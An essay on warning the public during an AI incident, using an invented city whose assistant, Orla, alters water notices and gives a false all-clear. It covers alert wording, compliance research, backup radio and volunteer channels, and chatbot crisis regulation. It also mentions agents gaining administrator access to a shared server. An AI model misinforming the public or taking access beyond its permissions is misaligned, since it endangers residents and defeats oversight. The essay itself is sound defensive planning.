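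Messages from mast to phone carry no signatures, so even a complete break of signatures would change nothing on that link, and the radio hijackers of 2025 got in through badly secured equipment. The danger would be greater at the gateway, where someone who could forge an authorised office's signature and get the message into IPAWS might reach a whole state, not just the neighbourhood that a fake mast reaches.

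Alert systems have one advantage over systems that protect secrets. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and read it years later, but a forger gains little from faking yesterday's flood warning. Alert systems therefore need new signatures before attackers can exploit a weakness in the old ones, but alerts sent before then are unaffected.

Post-quantum signatures would be harder to fit into the final links. Signatures in ML-DSA, a NIST scheme, are at least 2,420 bytes, about twice the maximum size of a phone alert. A 256-byte signature would add 8.6 seconds to the relay between radio stations, and an ML-DSA signature sent the same way would add about 80 seconds. Falcon, which NIST has also selected, has signatures of about 670 bytes, which would fit into a phone alert with a short text. In June 2026 the FCC asked whether its rules for signed broadcast alerts should take quantum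 computers into account. Since the companies have not said which algorithms are weak, the safest rule would require equipment that lets stations replace the signature scheme with a software update.

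## What a warning about AI should tell people to do

Residents can tell from a valid signature who sent a warning, but they also need to know what to do. Officials have had decades to work out the advice for floods and chemical leaks, and much less time for AI incidents. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) contains ready-made phrases for 48 hazards, from avalanches to hostage taking, but none for cyberattacks or AI failures. Its advice for a disrupted water supply is to avoid the area and wait for instructions, which wouldn't help a resident of the example city who is about to fill a kettle.

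### What a complete message contains

Researchers who study warnings want every message to cover the hazard, its location, the timing, what to do and who is speaking. Mileti and Sorensen ask for more detail on each than officials usually give. A warning about a dam should say how high the water will be and how fast it will arrive. It should also define "high ground", for example as anywhere higher than the top of City Hall.

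They also conclude that most people won't follow an instruction unless the warning gives a reason that makes sense to them. The US National Weather Service, for example, tells drivers caught in a dust storm to pull off the road and switch off their lights. Switching off the lights sounds dangerous until people learn that drivers behind may steer towards them and hit the parked car. Advice about an AI incident will often sound just as odd, because it may ask people to disbelieve a notice that seems to come from their water company.

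Mileti and Sorensen argue that a warning does not have to be short to hold people's attention, contrary to common belief. People in danger want information, and if the message is short, they turn to neighbours, superstition and guesswork for the rest. In the example city, they would turn to the faulty assistant.

American phone alerts allow 360 characters, up from 90 before 2019. *The Warning Lexicon* recommends giving the source, hazard, location, guidance and time, in that order. FEMA's *Writing an Effective Alert, Continued!* (2019) also advises putting the source first in short alerts. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the alerts it studied included all five. According to FEMA, the share was 21.1% for the longer alerts and 2.9% for the shorter ones, and only about a third of all alerts named their source.

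Extra space doesn't help if officials fill it with jargon. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a simulated alert about a chemical leak that orders everyone in an "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", which means they should stay indoors.

### What experiments have found

In *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, Sutton, Fischer and Wood tested what an instruction adds to a warning. They showed 273 students at a university in the southeastern United States a tweet about a tornado warning for Lexington, Kentucky. One group saw the weather service's standard tweet, which gave no advice. The other three groups saw versions that told them to take cover, in the text, in the picture or in both. After watching a short cat video meant to distract them, the students answered questions on scales from 1 to 5.

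| Average answer, out of 5 | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the message | 3.84 | 4.19 |
| Could decide what to do | 3.61 | 4.10 to 4.15 |
| Knew what to do and felt able to do it | 3.10 | 4.05 to 4.28 |
| Thought the action would keep them safe | 3.09 | 3.95 to 4.18 |
| Believed the warning | 4.36 | 4.38 to 4.62 (no significant difference) |
| Would look for more information first | 3.64 | 3.76 to 3.88 (no significant difference) |

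Advice made the largest difference to people's confidence that they could protect themselves, and it hardly mattered where in the tweet the advice appeared. Advice did not make the warning more believable or stop people from checking it. But most of these students had lived through tornado warnings and already believed this one. Residents would probably be much less convinced at first by a warning about altered water notices, so an office can't rely on clear instructions alone to persuade them.

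In a later experiment, standardised messages did raise belief. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared messages built from the lexicon with complete and incomplete messages of the kinds that offices send now, for hazards including blackouts and chemical releases. According to Sutton (2025), in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, the 973 participants from New York understood and believed the standardised messages better, and felt more able to act. The messages did not make them quicker to see themselves as at risk, better at deciding what to do or less inclined to look for more information. A repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities also favoured the standardised messages. Sutton helped to develop the lexicon and offers consulting on how to use it, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful.

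How much each of the five parts matters may depend on the hazard. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed one part at a time from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release, and found that the same omission had different effects in the two cases. These studies therefore don't show which part an AI warning could best do without.

All these experiments measured what people thought or intended after reading an invented warning. As the lexicon acknowledges, people tend to overestimate how readily they would act, and in a laboratory they have no neighbours or rising water to influence them. Studies of real notices are a better guide to how many people would follow the advice.

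### How many people follow simple advice

Boil-water notices offer some of the best evidence. *A meta-analysis of public compliance to boil water advisories* (Vedachalam, Spotte-Smith and Riha, 2016) combined 11 studies and found that a median of about 68% of people effectively complied. This figure accounts for people who never heard the notice and people who heard it but still did things like brush their teeth with tap water. The true share is probably lower, because the figure doesn't account for people who sometimes forgot to boil their water or drank it before they heard the notice. If half the example city's million residents live north of the river, 68% compliance would leave about 160,000 people swallowing unsafe water.

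Some towns do much better. In Konnerud, Norway, 92.3% of respondents remembered the notice and complied, according to *Compliance with a boil water advisory*. But only 26.3% of the residents invited had responded, and the figure may be too high if people who ignored the notice were also less likely to answer the questionnaire.

Compliance also depends on the circumstances of the incident. *The Causes and Circumstances of Drinking Water Incidents Impact Consumer Behaviour* compares a routine incident with a natural disaster. In the routine incident, 95.0% of respondents avoided drinking unboiled water, but only 64.6% also avoided it when cooking and brushing their teeth. In the disaster, the figures were 70.7% and 51.7%. About 15% of respondents in the routine incident unnecessarily washed their hands with boiled water. A notice should list the unsafe uses, since many people take "boil your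 water" to mean only the water they drink.

### What an AI incident allows people to do

Boiling water protects people from the consequences of an AI failure, but other incidents may call for action against the AI system itself. Six kinds of advice seem worth preparing.

Officials can tell people to stop using a product when the product is causing the harm, such as an app that recommends dangerous doses of medicine. Stopping can also do harm, depending on what people would use instead. Someone who relies on software to adjust an insulin pump could die if they simply switched it off, so the warning has to name a safe substitute. Product recalls suggest that many people won't respond. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that consumers had returned or otherwise dealt with about 6% of the recalled products in their hands, although that estimate leaves out products they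 threw away. By contrast, Samsung had recovered about 96% of its Galaxy Note 7 phones, which could catch fire, by January 2017, partly by sending software that limited how far they would charge. The operator of an online AI service can often withdraw it from everyone at once, so officials should ask for that before asking users to stop.

Disconnecting a device helps if an attacker or a faulty system controls that device, such as a home camera or router. It does nothing about a model running in a data centre, and unplugging a router may cut off a medical alarm or the household's only source of news. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested ways to get 220 customers of an internet provider to clean infected devices. Emails had no observable effect. Restricting customers' internet access and showing them instructions cleared 92% of infections within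 14 days, which is excellent for cleaning up after an incident but much too slow for an emergency.

If an AI system is impersonating relatives, employers or banks, people can protect themselves by confirming requests for money or information through another channel, which usually takes a few minutes. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. A Ferrari executive who grew suspicious of a call from a cloned voice asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. General advice to be careful seems to help much less. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 19,500 employees of a US health system, found that training lowered the rate at which they fell for simulated phishing emails by less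 than two percentage points. A warning should therefore give people a specific rule, such as "If a message tells you to move money today, call the number on your bank card first."

Telling people to ignore a named service is most useful when one channel is compromised and a reliable one remains. The example city needs to give this advice along with its boil-water notice. Someone who can turn on a radio loses little by following it, but a blind resident who uses the assistant to read the news, or someone who depends on it for translation, loses more. The office should limit the advice to the subjects on which the service has been wrong, and tell people where else to look.

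Preparing for a loss of power, water or payments makes sense if an attack is spreading or if officials plan to shut down networks to contain an AI system. A planned shutdown has a known starting time, and the wording for planned power cuts in *The Warning Lexicon* would need little change. It tells people to charge phones, test radio batteries and fill bottles with water by a stated hour. *The Warning Lexicon* also gives people another number to call if the emergency number is down, but it has nothing on payments. The Dutch central bank has suggested keeping €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. Naming an exact, modest amount is less likely to start a bank run than telling people to "withdraw some cash", but any such advice works better in an ordinary month than on the morning of an outage, when everyone would go to the cash machines at once.

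Pedestrians can easily keep away from affected vehicles or machines, and doing so protects them from any that can't follow. The warning has to describe the machines by their colour, markings or operator, because few people know what software a delivery robot runs. It should also tell people that a stopped machine may move again. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. People inside a vehicle need separate instructions, and people outside should leave disabling it to trained crews.

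A general instruction such as "beware of AI" would be useless because residents cannot tell which of the day's messages an AI system has handled.

### Could the warning make people doubt true information?

The main objection to warning people about a channel is that they may stop believing the true things it carries. General warnings seem to have this effect. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed about 3,000 Americans a mix of true and false headlines. Some participants first read a general warning about misleading articles on social media, which made them a little less likely to believe the false headlines but also less likely to believe the true ones.

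Labels on particular headlines worked better. Without a label, 29% of participants believed the false headlines, compared with 19% when the headlines were labelled "Disputed" and 16% when they were labelled "Rated false". Neither label affected belief in the true headlines. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that even fact-checks and media-literacy advice could make people more sceptical of accurate information.

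A general warning can lead people to reject more accurate notices than altered ones. Suppose a resident of the example city sees 20 notices in a day, 18 accurate and two altered. If a general warning leads the resident to reject one notice in ten, regardless of content, the resident would on average reject 1.8 accurate notices and only 0.2 altered ones. A warning that names the subject and the service might lead the resident to reject 80% of the altered notices, or 1.6 on average, and none of the accurate ones. These rates are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever most of what a faulty channel carries is still true.

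Detail also helps people discount something they have already read. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) gave some participants a general warning that the media don't always check facts before publishing, and gave others a detailed explanation of how people keep relying on information after it has been corrected. The detailed warning reduced that reliance more, but neither warning eliminated it.

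A specific warning may make people more trusting of whatever it leaves out. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people think the other false headlines were more accurate. Clayton and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find it. If the effect is real, a warning that Orla (a made-up name for the example city's assistant) is wrong about water could make residents trust it more about their banks. The office should therefore add each new subject to the warning as soon as its staff confirm a problem, and avoid implying that Orla is reliable about everything else.

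Reading headlines in a survey is very different from receiving a notice about one's own tap water. Doubts about a political story need not affect what people do, but a resident who doubts everything may not boil their water. Distrust of a compromised channel does little harm, though, if people have a better one. The experiments favour wording that names the service, the subject and the mistake. There is also a strong practical case for adding a replacement source, although these studies did not test it.

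### A poor alert and a better one

Suppose the emergency office sends one of the following alerts to phones at five past twelve. The first has 335 characters:

> EMERGENCY ALERT: An AI incident is affecting services that use large language models. Content may be fake. We advise you to be cautious and not to trust online information. A water advisory is in effect for zones N1-N4. Reports that the water is safe are false. Avoid AI where possible. Check official channels for further guidance.

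The second has 358:

> City Emergency Office, 12:05 PM: TAP WATER NORTH OF THE RIVER may carry bacteria that make you ill. BOIL it for 1 minute before drinking, cooking or brushing teeth. Start NOW. Stop only when a phone alert AND 98.5 FM say so. Some phones show altered notices. If a phone summary or Orla contradicts this warning, it is WRONG. For questions, call the number on your water bill.

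| | First alert | Second alert | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | None | The city's emergency office, at the start | People can't judge a warning from nobody |
| Hazard | "AI incident", "LLM-enabled services" | Bacteria that make people ill | Residents can see why boiling would help |
| Location | Zones N1-N4 | North of the river | Few people know their water zone |
| Action | "Exercise caution" | Boil for one minute, for three named uses | Many people forget about cooking and teeth |
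| Time | None | When the office sent it, when to start, when to stop | A later correction can refer to it, and a single forged all-clear is less likely to work |
| False information | Distrusts everything online | Names the faulty services, on this subject | Protects belief in accurate messages |
| Risk of bad shortening | Contains "the water is safe" | Contains no such phrase | A summariser could keep those words and drop "false" |
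| Checking | "Official channels" | A radio frequency and a familiar phone number | Neither depends on the model |

The second alert does not mention AI as such, so people who dismiss AI risk have less reason to stop reading. It also leaves out the banks, because adding them would crowd out the instructions about water.

The alert has weaknesses too. It has no room for a link to the city's website, which would give deaf residents a better way to check than the radio. People may confuse a "phone alert" with a "phone summary", since both appear on the same screen. Nobody has tested either message, but an office could show both to a few hundred residents in an ordinary week and ask what they would do.

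### When more is known

By the next day the office has test results, and Orla's developer has admitted that its software altered the notices. The office still doesn't know the cause. It could then send this:

> City Emergency Office, Wed 1 PM: KEEP BOILING tap water north of the river. Tests found bacteria. Only homes there need to boil it. CONFIRMED: software from Orla's maker changed our notices. NOT KNOWN: why, or whether anyone intended it. Do not use Orla or phone summaries for water news. Next update: 6 PM, by phone alert and on 98.5 FM.

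Mileti and Sorensen recommend that officials sound confident about the need to act even when the situation is uncertain. The follow-up does this by giving a firm instruction to keep boiling the water and expressing doubt only about the cause. If it began with "We are still investigating what happened," residents would be unsure whether they could stop boiling it.

A warning should describe the cause carefully because people remember the first explanation they hear. Calling it "rogue AI" or a "cyberattack" assigns blame before anyone has the evidence, and calling it a "glitch" suggests a harmless accident. "Software changed our notices" describes what staff saw and the developer confirmed, and will stay true whatever the investigation finds. If the developer had not confirmed it, the office could say "We compared 30 phones and found altered notices on 12", so that residents could judge the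 evidence themselves.

The office also tells people south of the river that they don't need to boil their water. Mileti and Sorensen point out that people who are not at risk need to know it, and here telling them saves half the city from a pointless chore.

Advice sometimes has to change. During the floods of 2007 in Gloucestershire, England, 140,000 homes lost their drinking water for up to 17 days. *Communication, perception and behaviour during a natural disaster* (Rundblad, Knapton and Hunter, 2010) describes how, when the supply returned, the authorities first told people not to drink the water and later told them to boil it. Someone who reads only the second notice might not realise that boiling had been inadequate the day before. A system that summarises both notices could easily combine them into advice that nobody gave. A message that changes the advice should therefore repeat what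 officials said before, as Mileti and Peek's rule requires, and give the time of the change.

The last message has to tell people what they can stop doing. In Sutton's example of an incomplete all-clear, the city of Portland announces that a bomb threat message is "cancelled" and that orders to stay indoors are "lifted". The improved version tells people that the threat is contained, the area is safe and they may return. In an experiment Sutton describes, complete messages like this left people more able to decide what to do and less inclined to look for more information. In the example city, the office would need to give two all-clears, probably on different days. Once the water is clean, residents can stop boiling it, but they should keep ignoring Orla's answers about water until someone outside the company has checked that the fault is gone.

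## Alternative warning channels: what could be built or kept

The emergency office in the example city sends residents to 98.5 FM and to the phone number on their water bill. That advice works only if someone is in the studio, residents have a way to listen, and the recorded phone message is up to date. A city can arrange all this before an incident, and can add other routes, such as volunteers who knock on doors or an agreement that the AI assistant's operator will show official alerts word for word.

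Leysia Palen, who studies disaster informatics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Scientific American that before mobile phones and social media, most people facing a disaster pieced together information from radio, neighbours and television. Some still do, so a city would be reviving an old habit.

The costs in the table are rough estimates for comparison only.

| Option | Whom it reaches | Rough cost | Main weakness |
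|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed local radio | Anyone with a radio, including in a car | About five salaries to keep one person in the studio at all hours | Few people tune in unless something prompts them |
| Weather radio | Owners of a receiver | $30 per receiver | Few households own one |
| Loudspeakers and voice sirens | People outdoors nearby | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Hard to hear indoors |
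| Satellite alerts | Compatible devices with a view of the sky | Little per person once the satellites are in orbit | Poor reception indoors |
| Volunteers and wardens | Households on their rounds | Training, equipment and a coordinator | Slow across a large city |
| Amateur radio | Emergency offices, hospitals and shelters | Small, since operators own most of the equipment | Doesn't reach the public directly |
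| Schools and clinics | Families, patients and neighbours | Printing and some training | Mostly closed at night |
| Household leaflet | Nearly every address | $1 per household | Can't contain today's news |
| Rules for AI-mediated channels | People who already use them | Engineering time, which the companies pay for | Needs a company that still controls its own systems |

### Broadcasts with no AI system in the path

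Nothing between a radio transmitter and a battery-powered receiver ranks, shortens or rewrites the message. The message is most vulnerable in the studio, before it is broadcast. The Iberian blackout showed how useful battery-powered radio can be when other channels fail.

In the early hours of January 18, 2002, a train derailed outside Minot, North Dakota, and released a cloud of ammonia that killed one man and injured hundreds. Police tried to phone the local station responsible for emergency broadcasts, which was running on automation overnight, and couldn't get through. The station's owner said the police had failed to use equipment that would have broadcast an alert automatically. Either way, the transmitter was working but no warning went out on it. A station that now fills its night hours with AI-written bulletins would also have nobody in the studio, and those bulletins might come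 from the same AI model the public needs to be warned about.

Truby's TIME essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* recommends "authenticated, analogue methods such as radio" for communicating in a crisis. Authentication is the harder part, because listeners can't check a signature on a voice and anyone can clone a presenter's voice. But to deceive a whole city, a forger would need a powerful transmitter or access to the studio, which the station can protect. A presenter who calls the emergency office back to confirm a warning before reading it out protects listeners better than a code would.

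American public stations have less money for broadcasting warnings than they did. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, two years of federal funding that would have gone mostly to local stations. While the Senate was debating the cut, an earthquake off Alaska set off a tsunami warning, and public radio stations there broadcast it. In January 2026 the board voted to dissolve the corporation, which had also distributed a FEMA grant for replacing stations' alert equipment. Stations in large cities can ask wealthy listeners for donations, but many rural stations relied on the federal money, and they often serve the places with the fewest other warning channels.

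Reform of the alert system itself has focused on other problems. *No warning-It's time to fix our broken public warning system* (Curry and McKinney, 2026) uses the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025 to argue that the United States relies on a fragmented, locally run system. Local governments in California had advance warning of the danger but didn't get evacuation alerts out in time. The FCC opened a review of the whole system in August 2025, and its June 2026 rules require broadcasters to protect their equipment better but don't fund overnight staff. In 2025, committees in both houses of Congress also approved a bill requiring carmakers to keep AM radio in new vehicles.

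European law is more favourable to public broadcasters, at least on paper. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires EU countries to give them adequate and predictable funding, but leaves each country to decide what is adequate. In Britain, the BBC's current charter runs out at the end of 2027.

There is some expert support for spending on local news. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes workshops in which 30 experts worked through four invented crises, including a bank run set off by false reports and deepfakes. Seven areas for action came up in all four, and Seger lists local and regional news first. Because the experts were judging scenarios, this is informed opinion rather than measurement. Still, the example city needs a reporter who knows the water engineer, and a national newsroom is unlikely to have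 one.

**Weather radio** can reach many more people than use it. The US network has about 1,000 transmitters, covers about 95% of the population and can carry warnings about chemical spills and other hazards at local officials' request. A city could buy receivers for care homes, schools and people who live alone. A simple text-to-speech program reads most of the bulletins aloud as written.

**Sirens** are not much use in an AI incident unless they can also broadcast speech. During the fire that killed about 100 people in Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023, the county's emergency manager did not sound the sirens. He said afterwards that residents associated them with tsunamis and might have fled uphill, towards the flames. A loudspeaker can tell people what to do. Many Japanese towns have networks of outdoor loudspeakers and play a tune on them every evening, so residents would notice a broken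 one within a day. But heavy rain and well-insulated walls muffle speech, so some people may hear only part of an instruction such as "boil your water".

Sirens are also easy to abuse if their control signal is poorly protected, and with sirens that broadcast speech, an intruder could give the public instructions. Late one night in April 2017, somebody used a radio signal to set off all 156 of Dallas's sirens, which sounded on and off for about an hour and a half. Thousands of people called 911.

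**Satellite alerts** can reach phones after mobile masts have failed. In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, the FCC let SpaceX and T-Mobile send emergency alerts from satellites directly to ordinary phones in the affected area. The EU has been developing a separate service on its Galileo navigation satellites, whose signals many phones already receive. Messages in the common format for such alerts are only 122 bits long, about 15 characters of ordinary text, so the satellite sends code numbers and the phone looks up the hazard and the advice in a stored list. This works for a tsunami, but a list compiled years earlier is unlikely to include advice such as "ignore altered notices about your water". Satellite alerts would be most useful for directing people to a radio station that can explain the rest.

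### People who carry the message

The best-known volunteer warning network is Bangladesh's Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which the government and the Red Crescent set up after a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970. Forecasters send warnings to local units by radio and phone. Volunteers then raise signal flags, go round with megaphones and hand-cranked sirens, and knock on doors. The programme has about 76,000 volunteers, half of them women.

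Haque and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, put the toll of the 1970 cyclone at 500,000 and that of Cyclone Sidr in 2007 at 4,234. The decline was not all due to the volunteers, because the country also built shelters and embankments and improved its forecasts. The programme already existed in April 1991, when another cyclone killed about 138,000 people, many of whom had no shelter within reach. Paul and Dutt (2010) interviewed survivors of Sidr for *Hazard Warnings and Responses to Evacuation Orders* and found that more than three-quarters had known about the warnings and evacuation orders before the cyclone arrived, but most had not left. The network is very good at delivering warnings, but whether people act on them depends partly on what else they have, such as a shelter within reach.

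Residents of the example city have kettles, so they can easily boil water, but volunteers would have to reach many homes over a large area. If the 500,000 people north of the river live in 200,000 households, 1,000 volunteers visiting 20 doors an hour would need ten hours to reach them all. But the phone alert will already have reached most of those homes. If the office keeps a list of 10,000 households that other channels are likely to miss, such as those of people who are deaf, housebound or without a mobile phone, the same volunteers could visit them in half an hour. Residents should be able to choose whether to join the list, and the office needs a paper copy.

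In an AI incident, a volunteer who checks the details with Orla, the faulty assistant, before setting out may repeat the false all-clear to residents, who may believe it because it comes from a neighbour. Volunteers should carry a printed statement from the office and read it out.

**Amateur radio** operators can pass messages between the emergency office, hospitals and shelters when phones and the internet are down. After Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's communications in 2017, the American Red Cross asked the national amateur radio association for up to 50 operators. Few residents own a radio that can receive these messages, so the operators' role is to supply information to the other warning channels.

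**Schools and clinics** already have staff whom people know, and a notice on the gate is hard to alter remotely. Many Swiss cantons also designate emergency meeting points, where people can get information and call for help if the power or the phones fail. The same arrangement would suit a compromised channel, but the alert would have to tell people to go to the meeting points, because phones in the example city would still work and show messages that everything was fine.

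### Instructions that arrive before the emergency

In November 2024, Sweden's civil contingencies agency began sending a 32-page brochure, *In case of crisis or war*, to more than five million households. It succeeds a 2018 brochure and others going back to 1943. The agency explains what the sirens mean, tells readers to listen to the public radio channel P4, and lists supplies to keep at home.

The agency writes that Sweden will never surrender if attacked, and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false". Someone who reads this in peacetime has already been told that a deepfake of the prime minister announcing a surrender is false. This works because a government can decide years ahead not to surrender. A warning about something nobody can know in advance, such as whether a city's water will be safe next March, cannot be prepared this way.

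A leaflet about AI incidents can therefore state very few facts in advance, but it can give people a procedure. For the example city, it might read: "If two sources disagree about your water, boil it until 98.5 FM and the recorded message on your water company's number both say you can stop." This rule suits only precautions as easy as boiling water. For banks, the leaflet could state a fact that is known in advance, such as that no bank will ever message customers asking them to move their money to keep it safe.

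The leaflet should name more than one place to turn. *A system under strain* (Full Fact, 2026) reports a YouGov poll of British adults from March 2026. When asked whom they would trust most in a national emergency, 17% chose none of the institutions listed, which included the police, the media and local authorities. Government departments' websites were the only source that more people trusted than distrusted for accurate information. Some of the 17% may be more willing to trust a water engineer, a pharmacist or a head teacher, though the poll didn't ask about these professions.

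Other countries have followed Sweden. The Netherlands began sending a booklet to some 8.5 million households in November 2025. The European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 urged households to prepare to manage alone for 72 hours. Governments can count the copies they deliver much more easily than they can measure how many people remember the contents. They could test this cheaply by phoning a few hundred households six months later and asking which radio station they would turn to.

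Beaty also suggests using the quiet period to show people typical fakes, including fabricated official warnings, before the season when they are likely to appear. Since AI incidents have no season, the water company could instead print an example of an altered notice on the back of a bill.

### Rules for the channels that do use AI

Many residents will look at their phones whatever the radio presenter tells them, so making the AI-mediated channels safer is worthwhile. The simplest rule is to pass official messages through unaltered. An ordinary program on the phone or in the app receives the alert, checks the signature, compares the area with the phone's location, and displays the sender's exact words in a box, without passing them through the language model. If a resident asks Orla about tap water, the same program puts the box above the answer. Google's dedicated tsunami alert already resembles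 this design.

The rule would not protect the example city, because it covers emergency alerts and the messages Orla altered were ordinary notices from the water company. To cover those notices, the program needs a list of senders whose messages no summariser may change, and somebody has to maintain it. Truby proposes that governments register trusted senders and prepare templates for alerts, and the register could serve as this list. Each sender added gives criminals another account to steal, so the list should include the water company and the health department but probably not every council office.

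Passing text through unaltered leaves out people who can't read it. Human translators can prepare the standard instructions to boil water, leave home or stay indoors in advance, and street names need no translation. The program can then select the version that matches the phone's language setting.

### Keeping the alert path separate

A separate alert channel does not protect people if it uses the same servers and passwords as the model it is meant to bypass. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a shared server in July 2026. Intruders or agents with such access to Orla's servers could change the alert box as well as Orla's answers. It would be safer if the phone's operating system, which a different company usually controls, displayed the alert, or if the operator ran the alert program on separate machines with separate staff.

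The program also needs a sensible default. Gruetzemacher argues that if an emergency circuit breaker for an AI system is compromised, the system should be disconnected rather than left running. The equivalent for a notification summariser is to show the original message whenever the check on it fails, so that the worst result is a long notification.

Operators could also offer a fallback feed without ranking. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to provide at least one version of their feed that doesn't depend on a profile of the user. Simply showing the newest posts first works badly in an emergency. If people publish 1,000 posts an hour about the water and a resident reads the latest 50, the city's notice is among those 50 for only three minutes. The fallback feed should therefore show only posts from a short list of official and local news accounts, with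 the current notice fixed at the top.

Beaty wants platforms to go further and switch to a crisis mode, in which they would put official alerts at the top of searches and timelines, slow the spread of posts containing words related to the hazard in the affected area, and make people click through a warning before reposting unverified material.

However, a filter on the word "water" would also hold back the true warnings that residents pass to one another, while pinning the official notice to the top would not.

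### Notices in chatbots, and who can require them

CETaS, the research centre that counted 15 crises with AI information threats, made its recommendations in February 2026. According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*, it wants chatbots to show a pop-up during an unfolding incident, warning users that they can't rely on the results. It also wants the British government to prepare a crisis plan for such threats, which would include severity thresholds and arrangements for sharing data with AI companies, according to Think Digital Partners. The researchers drew on interviews with 25 experts and a simulated incident.

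The pop-up makes sense because chatbots answer questions about a live event with whatever they find online, even when no reliable information exists yet (Stockwell, 2026, *Riot Starter*). But a notice that casts doubt on every result is the kind of general warning that also lowers belief in true information. It would work better with the official text directly underneath. If the official alert triggered the notice, the company wouldn't have to decide what counts as an incident, and the notice would be limited to one place and one subject.

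Stockwell also sees a more active role for chatbots. DebunkBot, which argues against conspiracy theories, reduced belief in them by 20% among 2,000 participants, and some of the effect lasted two months. But it argued from settled evidence, and an emergency office has very little of that in the first hour of an incident.

Full Fact's 2026 recommendations rely more on regulation. The charity wants Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to make the largest platforms, search engines and AI systems keep crisis communication plans and provide audited evidence that the plans work. During periods of high risk, these companies would also have to make reliable information more prominent, according to public thresholds and criteria. A new Information Resilience Unit would coordinate the national response and run exercises.

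Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol*, published on June 9, 2026, recommends that certain social media and similar services prepare a plan and a team for responding to crises, and review their response after each one. Large services would also open a direct line for the police. The measures still had to go through Parliament when Ofcom published them.

Ofcom's crisis measures would probably do nothing for the example city. Ofcom defines a crisis as a serious threat to public safety that is closely linked to a surge in certain illegal content, such as terrorism or hate, or in content harmful to children. A false summary about tap water fits neither category, unless perhaps a foreign state is behind it. The direct line is for the police, not for an emergency office or a water company. Ofcom considered including natural disasters, lawful misinformation and search engines, but left them all out.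 The measures cover generative AI only where a service also lets users share content.

Ofcom argues that the Online Safety Act gives it no power to go further. It also found little evidence that search engines spread such content the way social media do. In *The government must protect our democracy from serious information incidents*, published in The House, two Full Fact staff members accept that Ofcom lacks the power and conclude that Parliament should change the Act.

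The EU has broader powers under the Digital Services Act. In a serious crisis, the European Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to take special measures for up to three months, with one possible extension. The Commission first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators, so the procedure suits a pandemic or a war better than contaminated tap water that people need to hear about within hours.

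Relying on goodwill also has risks. When wildfires forced some 20,000 people to leave Yellowknife, Canada, in August 2023, Meta was deliberately blocking links to news on Facebook because of a law that would have made it pay publishers. Residents shared screenshots of news reports instead.

### A small package for the example city

The city can't afford everything, and doesn't need it. Four additions to its phone alert would cover most of the failures it is likely to face:

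- a contract with 98.5 FM for a person in the studio at all hours, a generator, and a direct line to the emergency office that doesn't use the internet
- printed notices at 40 schools and 20 clinics, with volunteers to visit the listed households
- a one-page card for every household, once a year with the water bill
- an agreement with Orla's operator and the main phone makers to show messages from registered senders word for word

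| Does it still work without... | The shared AI model? | The internet? | The alert gateway? | Mains power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone alert | Yes | Only if the office has another link to the gateway | No | Until the masts' batteries run out |
| 98.5 FM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the fuel lasts |
| Schools, clinics and volunteers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Household card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
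| Word-for-word messages | Only if the path is separate | No | Not for official alerts | Only briefly |

The package removes the shared model, the internet and the gateway as single points of failure, but the emergency office remains one. Every part except the card carries text that one duty officer wrote from one engineer's report. If that text is wrong and no second person catches it, the city will get the same mistake through four channels.

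On the day of the incident, the officer sends the phone alert at 12:05 and reads the same words over the line to the studio. The presenter repeats them every 15 minutes. Schools that can't print the notice copy it by hand in large letters, and volunteers collect their lists. Residents who find their card can see that it gives the same radio frequency as the alert, which is some evidence that the alert is real.

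### Cost, disuse and exclusion

Suppose the city has 400,000 households. The cards would cost $400,000 a year, five studio salaries another $400,000, and training, printing and drills about $200,000. The total would be $1 million a year, or $1 per resident. Giving radios to the 20,000 households most likely to need them would add a one-time $600,000.

That is a lot to spend on an AI incident that may never happen, but 98.5 FM and the volunteers would be just as useful in a flood or a blackout. If the package would avert $50 million of harm in an emergency, and the chance of an AI incident in which it would help is 1% a year, the expected annual benefit is $500,000, half the cost. Including a further 4% annual chance of emergencies such as floods and blackouts raises the expected benefit to $2.5 million. All these figures are invented, but the comparison suggests buying channels that serve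 several hazards and being sceptical of equipment that is useful only in AI incidents.

Disuse is a harder problem to fix. Batteries leak, volunteers move away, and the phone number on last year's card may no longer work. Channels with an everyday use last better. Broadcasting football commentary and other programmes all day also tests a local station's transmitter, and people already go to the school gate every morning. The volunteers could help at flu clinics or check on elderly neighbours in hot weather, which would also keep the list of households up to date.

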